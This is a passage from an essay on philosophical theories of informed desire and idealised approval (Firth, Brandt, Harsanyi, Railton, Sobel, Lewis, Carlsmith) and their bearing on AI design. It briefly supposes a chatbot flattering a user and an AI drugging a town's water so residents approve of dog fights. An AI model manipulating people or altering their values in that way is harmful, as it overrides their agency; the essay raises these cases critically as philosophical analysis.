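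OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The February 2025 version told models not to pursue their own agenda by steering users, for example through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. That describes a scheming adviser better than Ben's chatbot, which may have no agenda beyond a habit that training rewarded. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision organised around five values. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar in philosophy to the old one, and complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to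 do in difficult cases.

The emphasis on ability suggests a test that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. Developers could take the assistant away and see what the person can do. Ana should be able to solve problems she has never seen. Ben, after a month of praise, may be no better at telling a good line from a bad one, and less inclined to ask someone who can. The test works less well for advice about what to value, because there may be no agreed skill to measure.

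## Philosophical theories of the fully informed judge

There may be no skill to test after someone receives advice about what to value, but we can still ask what they would want if they knew more. Philosophers have asked this since at least Henry Sidgwick in 1874, mostly to define what is good for a person.

The simplest definition is that something is good for people if they want it. This fails because people can want harmful things out of ignorance. In an online essay on these theories, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to drink what is in a glass, thinking it is water when it is bleach. Ignorance can also stop people from wanting things that would benefit them. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, the philosopher David Sobel (2009) supposes that he would love pineapple if he tried it but has no desire to taste any.

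The natural fix is to count informed wants instead. The person at the table already prefers water to poison, so she only needs a true belief about the glass. Philosophers disagree about how much more she has to know and what to ask her once she knows it. They mostly agree that her informed wants make things good for her. Sobel stresses that, on this view, those wants don't just reliably indicate what was already good for her.

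### Firth's ideal observer

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth applied a similar idea to right and wrong. On his theory, to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it with a certain kind of approval. No such observer has to exist, as long as there is a fact about how one would react. Firth listed the observer's traits:

- **Omniscient** about non-ethical facts. If the observer also had to know which acts were right, the definition would be circular.
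- **Omnipercipient**, meaning able to imagine all those facts, and the consequences of every possible act, as vividly as if perceiving them. Someone can know that a famine killed a million people and feel nothing.
- **Disinterested**, meaning without any special interest in particular people or things. The observer can want hungry children to be fed, but not want one child fed first because it is the observer's own.
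- **Dispassionate**, meaning without emotions directed at particular people, such as jealousy of a rival.
- **Consistent**, meaning that the observer always reacts in the same way to the same act.
- **Normal** in other respects. Without ordinary human feelings, an observer might know everything and approve of nothing.

The philosopher Jason Kawall explains that in ideal observer theories, the observer's attitude makes an act right, rather than merely detecting that it is right. This makes disagreement between observers a serious problem. Richard Brandt objected in 1955 that two observers with all of Firth's traits might still react differently, because normal people differ. If one approved of an act and the other disapproved, ideal observers would neither all approve nor all disapprove, so the act would be neither right nor wrong.

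Firth's list suits a judge who has to be fair to everyone. It is less useful for finding out what is good for one person, because it removes the attachments that make up much of an individual's life. A mother's good, for example, includes her own children doing well. Theories of a person's good therefore start from that person's wants and change as little as possible.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

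Brandt's own theory, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), tests desires one at a time. He called the test cognitive psychotherapy, but people can do it without a therapist. According to Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, they repeatedly bring the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the appropriate time. A desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise. For example, a smoker's craving is irrational if picturing the inside of his lungs every time he wanted a cigarette would eventually make it fade.

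Brandt drew the method from real therapies but kept only the parts that work through facts and logic. He excluded the prestige of another person, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. Any of these could bring someone else's values into the result. For example, a doctor may show the smoker an X-ray but may not call smoking a filthy habit.

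He expected several kinds of desire to fail the test. Some rest on false beliefs, and others come from a culture that taught people to want things their own experience would never have led them to want. People also generalise from untypical examples, as when one bad dog puts a child off all dogs, and they exaggerate the importance of things they lacked when young. The test can also create desires. Ana, who gave up on university because nobody she knew had gone, might start to want it once she had a vivid idea of what it was like and how many people like her got in.

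Some desires are so deeply ingrained from childhood that no amount of information would change them, and Brandt accepted that these count as rational. Sennett considers this a serious mistake, because it counts as rational the desires of a compulsive eater who fully understands the dangers and an alcoholic who goes on drinking after losing his family and his job. He suggests instead that desires Brandt's test would change are irrational, those it would create or strengthen are rational, and those it wouldn't affect are neither. This avoids calling the alcoholic's craving rational but gives no reason to discount it. Brandt's test can show that a desire depends on ignorance, but not that it is bad for someone who fully understands it. Evaluative judgements could show that, but Brandt had ruled them out.

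### Harsanyi's true preferences

The economist John Harsanyi wanted a measure of people's interests that society could add up. Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1982), proposed that people make moral judgements by asking which society they would choose if they had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. Firth's observer is impartial because it has no attachments. Harsanyi's chooser is impartial because the attachments could turn out to be anyone's. Such a chooser would rank societies by the average

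W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

where Uⱼ measures how well the society satisfies the preferences of person j, and n is the number of people.

Averaging those preferences would include any mistakes behind them, so Harsanyi used people's true preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. He also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism or envy, even when they were well informed.

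Harsanyi's later lecture *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* discusses some cases. Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, wrongly believing that it works better than medicine A. His informed preference is for A, because he wants to recover. Drug addiction is harder, because an addict may already know all the facts. Harsanyi defers to the addict's own careful judgement. If an addict concludes after reflection that he would be better off without the drug and seeks medical help, his informed preference is to stop, even if he often gives in. If he concludes after equal care that he would be better off continuing, Harsanyi accepts that too. People dying in pain may also decide differently. Most would presumably take strong painkillers, but Freud refused them because he wanted to think clearly.

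Harsanyi also excludes what he calls spurious preferences, such as a neurotic person's compulsion to wash their hands over and over, or fashionable tastes that people have talked themselves into having. He can therefore discount the alcoholic's craving, which Brandt had no way to do. But someone has to decide which wants are compulsions, and they can't do that from information alone.

### Why the informed self gives advice

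Suppose a woman wants to see a film tonight, and it would be good for her to look up when it starts. A fully informed version of her would already know the time and would not want to look it up. If the woman's good were whatever this informed self wanted for herself, it would not include looking up the time. The same goes for anything that is good for people because they lack knowledge, such as lessons or a map.

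Greater knowledge can also give the informed self desires that don't suit the actual person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to love proving theorems. That self's wish to tackle a hard problem is very weak evidence of what would be good for the labourer.

Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids both problems by asking the informed self for advice. He calls the actual person A. A+ is the same person with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no faults in reasoning from ends to means. Roughly,

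X is good for A if and only if A+ would want A to seek X, were A+ to find himself in A's situation.

A+, the fully informed version of A, doesn't need to look up the film times, but he would want A to, because A doesn't know them. Similarly, an overseer who rates an AI's action by what the AI knew is judging what an agent with that knowledge should do.

Railton's main example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, though he can't tell from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, even though he also knows how distasteful Lonnie finds them. Another traveller, Tad, has the same complaint but happens to want clear liquids. Tad drinks them and recovers, while Lonnie stays listless. Railton takes this as evidence that a person's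 good is a real feature of the world, since it helps explain why one traveller gets better.

Railton thinks the liquids are good for Lonnie because of the facts behind Lonnie-Plus's opinion, including Lonnie's constitution, his tastes and what he can get to drink. The opinion itself doesn't make them good. Railton compares this with radioactive decay. If a decay event has a one-in-five chance of happening, an ideally informed person would give it that probability, but that person's judgment doesn't make the probability one in five.

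Railton also sees that turning A into A+ may disturb the wants he is trying to measure, much as asking people about their preferences can change those preferences. A+ may find several different lives equally good for A. A+ may also recommend things that most of us find repellent, because some people may need them to flourish. Railton accepts this, and would rather call such things immoral or ugly than deny that they could be good for anyone. David Lewis, who also tied value to desires under ideal conditions, asked what people would want to want if they could fully imagine it.

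### Definition or practical standard

Connie Rosati named accounts like Railton's "ideal advisor theories". Most objections to them concern how well they work as definitions. As crazy88 and a co-author point out, a definition of the good has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, but a practical standard only has to help someone find out what is good for a person, which it can do despite some mistakes. They draw this distinction to defend coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for an AI to work out what humanity would want on reflection.

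In *Against utilitarianism*, gwern summarizes Sobel's argument and rejects the premise that the judge must never err. Without that premise, a judge can have incomplete information and sometimes contradict itself. He also argues that the premise would rule out every moral system, since one can devise cases that defeat any of them. This reply is strong against objections about rare or exotic cases, but weaker against objections that imply the judge always errs in the same direction.

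### Too many voices

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. One of his objections is that people's outlooks change with time, so each person has many informed selves, who may disagree. Suppose a woman could tour as a musician, train as a doctor or stay near her family. Informed versions of her at 25, 45 and 65 score these lives as follows (the numbers are invented).

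| Informed self | Tour | Train as a doctor | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 25 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| At 45 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| At 65 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 19 | 15 |

Voting doesn't help her, because two of the three prefer touring to medicine, two prefer medicine to staying, and two prefer staying to touring. Adding the scores favours medicine, but only because all three used a scale from 0 to 10. If the 65-year-old felt everything twice as strongly and used a scale from 0 to 20, the totals would be 20, 19 and 25, and staying would win. Someone who was fully informed would still have to decide how to compare strength of feeling at different ages.

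Railton and Harsanyi both avoid adding the scores up. Railton suggests that what is good for someone at a given time depends on the facts about them at that time. Harsanyi uses only a person's present informed preferences. The 25-year-old would then go on tour. But her choice also determines how she will live at 65, and it seems arbitrary to ignore how she will see it then.

Another reply is to accept that some lives have no definite ranking. torekp, commenting on gwern's summary, compares well-being with baldness. A good definition of baldness should leave some cases undecided, and a good account of well-being could leave some pairs of lives unranked. Sobel's objection therefore defeats a definition meant to rank all lives, but not one that allows gaps. It doesn't defeat a practical standard either, provided somebody chooses a way to combine the voices. crazy88 and the co-author suggest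 a parliament in which the different selves vote and trade. The woman would still have to accept that another reasonable method could have led to her going to medical school.

### Lives that one has to live to understand

Two more of Sobel's objections concern how the informed self learns about other lives. He argues that people can judge some lives properly only by experiencing them. One of his examples is the life of an Amish person who doesn't know what else society has to offer. A written report would not convey what it is like to live that way.

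The informed self could instead live all the possible lives one after another. But if she has already lived in cities and travelled the world, she can't experience the Amish life as someone who knows nothing else. So she would have to lose her memory before each new life, then recover all her memories after the last one and compare the lives. Sobel considers this amnesia model the most plausible version but argues that it fails too.

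One problem is that remembering a life is very different from living it. Suppose the Amish person was content. The informed self remembers that contentment, but she has also been a jazz singer and a surgeon, and may now find the Amish life stifling. She can't tell from the facts whether to trust the contentment or her present distaste, because both are reactions to the same life.

Regaining the memories of thousands of lives at once might also drive her mad. Adding sanity to the list of ideal conditions may not solve this, because anyone who could stay sane may be too unlike the original person for their advice to settle what is good for that person.

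Defenders have questioned whether the judge needs either experience or precision. In a 2006 doctoral thesis, Anton Tupa argued that an advisor can judge a life from facts about it without taking up its viewpoint. He doubted that knowing what something is like matters much to evaluating it. This seems right for Lonnie's drink but doubtful for a religious life, where the experience may be much of what people value. In a master's thesis from the same year, Stephen Campbell proposed comparing lives in pairs, with a points system to break ties. Such a ranking could be roughly right without being exact, as people's rankings of ice cream flavours usually are. gwern dismisses the worry about madness, arguing that a limit of human brains need not apply to an ideal judge. He is right that a different kind of mind might cope, but the objection is that it may no longer be the person's own.

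Both problems defeat a definition that requires the advisor to have lived every possible life and to compare them all without distortion. A practical standard can avoid amnesia by requiring less of the advisor. A business owner doesn't need to have lived as a monk to judge whether her accounts are in order. But if she were deciding whether to become a monk, she would have to rely partly on other people's reports.

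### What the advisor wants for the person

In Sobel's remaining objection, the advisor has enjoyed a life so perfect that she thinks her actual self would be better off dead. A healthy person might think the same about living with severe brain damage, mainly because of the contrast with their current life, even though life after the injury could still be worth living. An advisor who makes this mistake judges her actual self's life by how far it falls short of her own rather than by how well her actual self is doing.

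Railton's wording helps a little, because A+ must consider what to want if he were in A's place. But Railton concedes that A+ may be psychologically unable to put his own desires aside. Campbell suggests that an advisor who had lived countless lives might learn to appreciate the modest ones. This is possible, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

Shemmer raises a more general difficulty. An advisor who wants a life of leisure for himself might want a life of hard work for his actual self. That wouldn't show that hard work was good for the actual self, because the advisor might enjoy seeing him suffer. One could require the advisor to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting to promote someone's well-being, which the theory is supposed to define. Requiring the advisor to want whatever the actual self would enjoy has a similar flaw, since the theory was also meant to explain pleasure.

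Shemmer tries to avoid the circle by requiring that the advice be reasonable. The advisor must be able to justify it, at least in principle, to someone whom the actual person has good reason to trust. In one case, an informed self has a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require. The informed self would like his actual self to convert too, but it would be unreasonable for the actual self to convert just because he was told to. The condition excludes such advice, but it also excludes too much. Shemmer concludes that what an informed self could reasonably want for us depends on what the informed self could reliably convey, and that this falls short of what we ordinarily mean by well-being.

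The problem of benevolence defeats Railton's definition unless he can explain the advisor's goodwill without mentioning well-being. A practical standard avoids this problem because it isn't a definition, so it can require a judge who is benevolent in the everyday sense. But even a benevolent advisor might think the person better off dead and recommend death out of pity. This objection defeats any definition or practical standard that relies on an advisor used to near-perfection, and crazy88 and the co-author concede that their parliament may not solve it. It is much less of a concern for a judge who has only learned some facts about the matter at hand.

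### Whether the advice has authority

Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) contains two arguments, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. The first starts from the claim that people's good must connect with what they care about. To understand all of a person's options, the advisor may need emotional capacities that the person lacks. Suppose someone freely points out her friends' failings. To grasp how much this hurts them, her advisor must be able to feel for them. The advisor then wants her to stop, but if she has no empathy herself, the advice may not matter to her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of himself wants him to order chocolate pie.

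Shemmer notes that Rosati herself is unsure how strong this argument is. Rosati allows that an informed self can have authority without being the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as its standpoint addresses the concerns that made us want better information. The woman who might have drunk bleach already wanted to avoid poison, so she has good reason to listen to her informed self. The tactless friend may never have wanted to know how to be kinder, so an informed self's advice on that may lack the same authority.

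Rosati starts from the claim that something can be good for people only if they are capable of caring about it. Sarch (2010) examines and rejects five arguments she gives for this claim. Rosati also says that full-information accounts tie people too closely to their current motives, when they may have ideals that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu (1997) replies that such ideals are part of what motivates people, so the informed self can take them into account. If the tactless friend has ever wished to be more considerate, her advisor's view has some authority over her.

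The argument defeats a full-information definition only if a person's good must be something they could care about, which is disputed. For a practical standard, much depends on how different the judge is from the actual person. People usually accept correction from a version of themselves who knows one more relevant fact, such as what a bottle contains. They have less reason to accept it from a version with different emotions, and might fairly object that such a judge is like a stranger controlling their lives.

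### Whether one person could take everything in

Rosati's second argument is that the idea of a fully informed advisor may be incoherent. Comparing liquorice ice cream with peach is easy, because eating one flavour doesn't change a person's tastes. But someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. Normally, a person must be of a certain kind to fully appreciate one of these lives, and of a different kind to fully appreciate the other. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

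Shemmer thinks this argument, which he also finds in Sobel, succeeds against the standard view. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that the advisor is hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible. Beaulieu argues that a good enough memory would allow one person to appreciate very different outlooks. But an advisor who remembers both lives perfectly still needs some basis for choosing between them.

Another reply drops the advisor. On Railton's account, facts about the person and the world make something good for them, so the advisor may be only a helpful way to picture those facts. torekp suggests consulting the facts directly, by studying which things, such as friendship, knowledge or fun, people come to want more as they learn more. This might not settle the choice between two lives that develop opposite sensibilities, since the facts would have to include some basis for comparing the two lives.

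Norlin's simplest suggestion is to ask what people would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know. The argument doesn't apply to that definition, and he thinks Rosati might accept it. The argument does defeat a definition that requires one person to appreciate every possible life fully. It doesn't defeat a practical standard, because no real judge has to know everything.

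### How much information, and in what form

Limiting what the advisor knows means deciding how much information is enough. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), Don Loeb largely agrees with Sobel but concentrates on practical obstacles. It could take lifetimes to learn enough, and the verdict may keep changing as more information comes in. Brandt had limited the relevant facts to those available to the science of the person's own time. Loeb replies that this makes people's good depend implausibly on when they live. For example, a smoker in 1900 could have learned everything doctors knew and still wanted cigarettes, even though the smoke was damaging his lungs.

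gwern answers that shortage of time is a problem for human beings and not for a sufficiently powerful judge. That removes the worry about lifetimes but not the one about stopping. If the verdict at 1,000 facts differs from the verdict at 2,000, a definition with a cutoff needs a reason for it. A practical standard can stop when further information seems unlikely to change the answer, and reopen the question if that proves wrong. Loeb's objection therefore defeats a definition tied to the knowledge of a particular time, but only makes a practical standard less certain.

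In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), J. David Velleman argued that people can represent the same facts in different ways, and that what they want may depend on which way they use. Suppose a patient is deciding whether to have an operation. She could study a table of survival rates, watch a film of the surgery or listen to a former patient describe the recovery. All three could be accurate and vivid, but the film might put her off while the former patient's account reassured her. Brandt's requirement that information be ideally vivid doesn't determine which version she should use.

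Using all three wouldn't settle the matter. Brandt's method works by repetition, so a fact that she pictures a hundred times will probably affect her more than one she pictures twice. To say that one programme is fairer than another, she would need a view about how much each fact ought to count. Brandt wanted to rely only on facts and logic, which don't supply that view. Railton's account faces a similar risk. He hopes to work out what A+ would want by tracing the effects of successive changes in belief, but admits that it is "a big 'if'" whether the final result would be the same regardless of their order.

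A defender could count a desire as rational only if it would survive every accurate and vivid presentation of the facts. This definition would still handle easy cases such as the wish to drink the bleach, which would survive none of them. But the patient's wish for the operation might survive some presentations and not others, and the definition would not settle whether it is rational. Velleman's objection therefore defeats any definition meant to settle such cases by information alone.

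It is also a serious problem for a practical standard, because whoever chooses the presentation can steer the patient. She can partly protect herself by going through the facts in several forms and orders, ideally with help from people who want her to make different choices. She has more reason to trust her answer if it stays the same throughout. If it changes, she should treat the question as open and, if she can wait, avoid an irreversible choice.

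## Why idealised approval should carry authority

Suppose the patient, fully informed and thinking clearly, would approve of the operation however she went through the facts. She can still ask why that should settle anything for her now, while she is frightened and would rather go home. Her informed self knows more about survival rates, but it is less clear whether that self also knows more about what is good for her or just reacts to the survival rates differently.

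### Making things good, or showing what is good

Idealised approval might make things good, so that an action is good because a suitable judge would approve of it. Or it might only be evidence of what is good, as a doctor's opinion is evidence of an illness but does not determine whether the patient has it. Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, calls the first view idealising subjectivism. He defines it as the view that something is valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, that person would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealisation. The words "and because" rule out the possibility that fully informed people would approve of kindness because they had learned that it is valuable. Their approval would then match what is good in every case without making anything good.

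The two views differ most when a verdict is surprising. Suppose an AI predicts that the residents of a town, if fully informed, would approve of closing their only school. On either view, we should first doubt the prediction. But if we become sure it is right, and approval is evidence, we still have to weigh that approval against everything else we know. Suppose only 1 in 100 proposals of this kind is good, and ideal judges are right about 95% of them, good and bad alike. Out of 10,000 proposals, they would approve 95 of the 100 good ones and 495 of the 9,900 bad ones, so only about 16% of the approved proposals would be good. Approval makes the closure about sixteen times more likely to be good, but the school should probably still stay open.

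If approval makes things good, this calculation makes no sense, because an ideal judge has no error rate. Closing the school is then good, and our surprise only shows how far we are from ideal conditions. We could still argue that the conditions were wrong, but if our only reason is that we dislike the result, we are using our present judgement to overrule the one that was supposed to correct it. When designing an AI, people who treat ideal approval as evidence have a reason to let other considerations block a plan even when they are certain that the ideal judge would approve.

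### Lewis's dispositional theory

David Lewis developed a version of the first view in his 1989 paper *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999). He holds that something of the right kind is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it in ideal conditions. He then has to explain what valuing is, what kinds of thing can be values, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. He also has to say whether the "if and only if" holds only as things actually are or in every possible situation.

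For Lewis, valuing something means wanting to want it, so a smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes doesn't value them. Sobel notes that a judge in Lewis's ideal conditions needs a perfectly accurate imagination but not every true fact. To judge whether to live by the sea, for example, she has to picture that life correctly but doesn't need to know the chemistry of salt water.

The theory requires nothing beyond human psychology, and it explains why values can motivate people. It also leaves room for error, because people can be wrong about what they would value in better conditions. Lewis called it "subjectivism with bells and whistles" (quoted in Nolan 2021, *What Would Lewis Do?*).

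People might react differently even in ideal conditions, so it is unclear whom "we" should cover. Normal human differences raised a similar problem for Firth's observers, and Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls it a recurring problem for dispositional theories. One response is to let "we" cover fewer people, eventually perhaps only the speaker. Nolan reads Lewis as holding, roughly, that what someone correctly calls good depends on that person's own attitudes. Two people who argue about euthanasia might then both be right, each about their own values, and it becomes hard to say what they disagree about.

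### Altered approvers

If approval makes things good, it seems that anyone who can change what people would approve of can change what is good. Suppose the residents of a town hate dog fights, and would still hate them however much they learned. An AI adds a drug to the water supply that makes them love dog fights. They know about the drug and what the dogs feel, but they approve anyway. On the simplest reading of the definition, the AI has made dog fights good rather than corrupted the residents' judgement. An AI that aimed to create value could then do so by changing people as well as by serving them. Idealising the residents doesn't help, because the drug has also changed what they would approve of with full information.

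Philosophers can avoid this result by defining good things as those that people with our actual, present dispositions would approve of in ideal conditions, and by applying that standard even to imagined futures. Drugging the town's residents so that they approve of dog fights would then not make dog fights good, just as shrinking every ruler in the town would not make the residents taller.

Lewis says that his theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but that it "comes too close for comfort". We can see why if we suppose that the drugged residents adopt the same definition, because when they use it, "we, as we actually are" refers to them.

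| Speaker | People the definition refers to | "Dog fights are good" |
|---|---|---|
| A resident before the drug | People who hate dog fights | False |
| A resident after the drug | People who love dog fights | True |

Each resident is right by their own standard, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one standard to the other. We can use it to condemn what the AI did, but not to show that the drugged residents have missed anything.

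That may be enough for someone who only wants an AI that won't drug the water. If its designers tie its standard to the residents' dispositions on a particular date, the AI gains nothing by drugging them. But the date has to stay fixed. An AI that updates its standard every morning has no reason on Monday to drug anyone, but any accidental change in the residents' dispositions that day becomes part of its standard on Tuesday.

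This solution has two problems. The first is parochialism, since it favours whoever is around when the definition is fixed. A neighbouring town that had always loved dog fights would be equally entitled to fix the definition to its own residents. Smith (1989), writing for the same symposium as Lewis, describes the second, related problem. Someone who cares about justice can use that attitude to criticise a possible version of himself who doesn't. He also seems able to ask whether he should have the attitude he actually has, but if our actual attitudes define the standard, he has nothing to judge that attitude by. Smith admits to panic at the thought that he can't really ask this question.

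The other drawback is that present mistakes become permanent. Ideal conditions correct only the mistakes that come from missing facts. Suppose the people of the neighbouring town know exactly what the dogs feel and don't mind. Over fifty years, without learning any new facts, their grandchildren come to pity the dogs. An AI tied to the grandparents' approval would count this as a change for the worse and might try to prevent it. Formal objectives that score an AI by people's original wants can entrench those wants in the same way. It would help if the grandparents wanted their descendants to be free to outgrow their views, because the fixed standard would then include that wish, but some people want the opposite.

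### Enoch's watch

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asked how anyone who thinks approval makes things good could justify idealising the judge. Sobel describes the argument in detail. Before relying on a watch, we may replace its battery and clean its mechanism. This makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch in good order is more likely to show it correctly. But if the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery could never make it wrong, and we would have no reason to replace the battery.

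If value is independent of what anyone thinks, information and a vivid imagination help a person judge it more accurately. If approval creates value, however, it is hard to see why an ignorant and irritable person's approval shouldn't create it just as well. Enoch suspects that philosophers add the ideal conditions to get the answers they already believe in.

Enoch considers several ways to defend idealising. One is that actual desires give absurd results in cases like the glass of bleach, and informed desires do better. He replies that philosophers could construct any number of theories to fit the right answers, so a theory needs something more in its favour. Another defence draws on Lewis's observation that people who are unsure what is good for them try to imagine their options more fully. Enoch thinks the best explanation of this habit is that people believe, rightly or wrongly, that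 there is something to discover.

A defender could instead admit that the theory changes our ordinary idea of value. Perhaps that idea contains a mistake, and value as idealised approval is the closest thing to it that exists. Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't refute this position. Sobel considers Enoch's concession a large one, since Lewis, Railton and Brandt all offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

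### Sobel's reply

Sobel also offers a reason to idealise that doesn't require any value beyond desire. In one of his examples, a woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be miserable together. She wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. If desiring something makes it good, the desire should at least be for the thing as it really is, and information ensures this.

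He compares this with finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. Testers can have people clean their palates between samples, arrive equally hungry and taste the flavours in different orders. The testers don't need an opinion about which flavour should win, and can run the test without knowing which is which. The procedure helps people get a fact right, but that fact is what each flavour tastes like, not which one is best.

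Enoch also argues that anyone who bases value on desire should start with actual desires, because only these connect people's good with who they are. Sobel finds this unconvincing. He argues that visitors who ask local people where to eat don't find the advice alien just because it concerns food they don't yet want. He adds that Enoch's approach would give authority to desires that people have but reject in themselves. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

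Sobel's reply seems right, but it only justifies some kinds of idealisation. It supports giving the judge relevant facts and an accurate sense of what the options are like, but it supports making the judge kinder, more consistent or more patient only where that helps the judge see the options as they are. Informed approval therefore has a justification that more ambitious forms of idealised approval lack. Even that justification is incomplete, because equally accurate descriptions can make the same option look different, as they did with the patient's operation.

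### Which idealised self?

Carlsmith had regarded idealising subjectivism as roughly his best guess about the nature of value, but he came to suspect that much of its appeal comes from easy cases. In one such case, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy and only needs to learn that it is a simple robot that feels nothing. Harriet's case is harder because she wants a colleague to suffer and also wishes she didn't want that. Giovanni believes that he must not let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that he may buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases do not differ morally. Learning more facts would not settle which of Harriet's desires should take priority or which belief Giovanni should give up.

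Idealisation is meant to turn people's muddled values into consistent ones. People don't have a built-in goal, like a robot designed to make paperclips, that we could use to check the result. If they did, we could read the goal directly and wouldn't need idealisation. On this view, their values are whatever the process produces, so we have no independent way to tell whether it went wrong. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it may call it brainwashing, but after reading it she will think it opened her eyes, so someone has to decide whether her ideal self reads it.

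Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the idealisation process. One is to ignore the person's attitudes altogether, in which case the best candidate is full information. But a being that knew everything might be nothing like the person it came from. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light that compute something no human can understand. Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies. This other self tells him that would be a dreadful mistake, and he can't tell whether it has discovered something precious or gone wrong. Similarly, few people would let a superintelligence developed from a dog's mind decide whether a vet should put the dog down.

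Full information may also fail to produce a single answer. Railton's worry about the order of learning applies here too, and the facts don't determine how to settle a conflict between values. A process that protected Giovanni's firmest conviction might keep the duty to the drowning child and extend it to distant children, leading him to give away much of his income. A process that protected the customs he lives by might keep his freedom to buy suits. Both seem reasonable. The setting in which someone reflects could also affect the answer. Many people form their moral commitments in response to urgent need, but someone reflecting for a thousand years while the world stands still would face no emergencies, and might care less about preventing them.

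A second option is to use whichever process of reflection the person now favours. But people are as confused about how to reflect as they are about other things, and their choice might depend on something as trivial as the weather. This option also puts their opinions about reflection above all their other opinions and beyond criticism. If someone's favoured method implied that she should stop caring about her children, she could reasonably conclude that the method was flawed.

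The third is to use the process that the person would choose if idealised, which is circular, like telling a committee that can't agree on a voting system to choose one using the best voting system. It also isn't enough that people would endorse the process after going through it, since brainwashing or Ben's month of flattery could pass that test. Having more judges check each step doesn't settle which process to use either. Even if ten copies of a person could think about each step for a thousand years, a hundred copies thinking for longer might find a mistake that the ten had missed.

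### Obeying a hypothetical self

Carlsmith also objects that the view makes people too passive. Suppose a woman believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information. Once she has full information, she should do whatever she would do in exactly this situation, which is what she is trying to decide. Her theory makes whatever she chooses right, but it doesn't help her choose. Carlsmith accepts that this problem doesn't affect every version of the view. If value depends on desires, for instance, she may just notice what she wants. He still thinks that treating every choice as an attempt to match some better self leaves out the act of deciding.

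What survives, in Carlsmith's opinion, is fairly mundane. People can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and they can choose how much authority to give to various hypothetical selves. A friend of his was upset by the thought that his own ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend doesn't have to follow that self, and can treat the fact that he would become such a person as one more fact to respond to. Carlsmith treats ideal selves as advisers and trusts the less exotic ones more. For example, he would be inclined to listen to a version of himself who could travel anywhere and watch any life up close but was not much cleverer than he is.

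Defenders can hope that all reasonable processes of idealisation reach similar verdicts. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, but nobody has shown it to be true. Defenders can also accept some disagreement. Probably none of a person's plausible ideal selves wants to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible, so the verdicts against doing these things are secure even if the selves disagree about much else. I put most weight on the second reply, because an AI could act on the verdicts that nearly all the processes share and leave other decisions to people.

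One can also argue for betting that different processes of idealisation converge. If they do, someone who ignores them may miss the right answer. If they don't, no answer is better than any other, so she loses nothing by following one of them. This argument makes sense for people with few settled values. But a woman who has spent her life protecting animals does have something to lose, because the process she follows might end with her no longer caring about them.

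Carlsmith's last objection matters even for an AI that is supposed to defer passively to its overseer, because the overseer can't be passive too. If she asks the AI what to think, and it answers by predicting what she would think on reflection, each is relying on the other to decide.

### A well-informed sadist

Suppose a man enjoys hurting people. He knows exactly what his victims feel, he reasons well, and unlike Harriet he is glad to have the desires he has. If idealised approval makes things good, cruelty is good relative to him. Carlsmith considers such results an obvious implication of the view, not a hidden flaw. Its defenders can still say that the man's cruelty is bad relative to almost everyone else, who have good reason to stop him, but they can't say that he is making a mistake.

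Smith thinks that we can morally criticise someone only if he has made a mistake. Otherwise, calling him malignant would be much like saying he comes from Berlin. Smith's own dispositional theory defines right actions as those people would want to do if they reasoned by valid moral principles. His example of such a principle is that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, this counts in favour of relieving it. A sadist who sees the pain and has no desire to relieve it would then be reasoning badly, like someone who wants to catch a train, knows he must leave now, and has no desire to leave.

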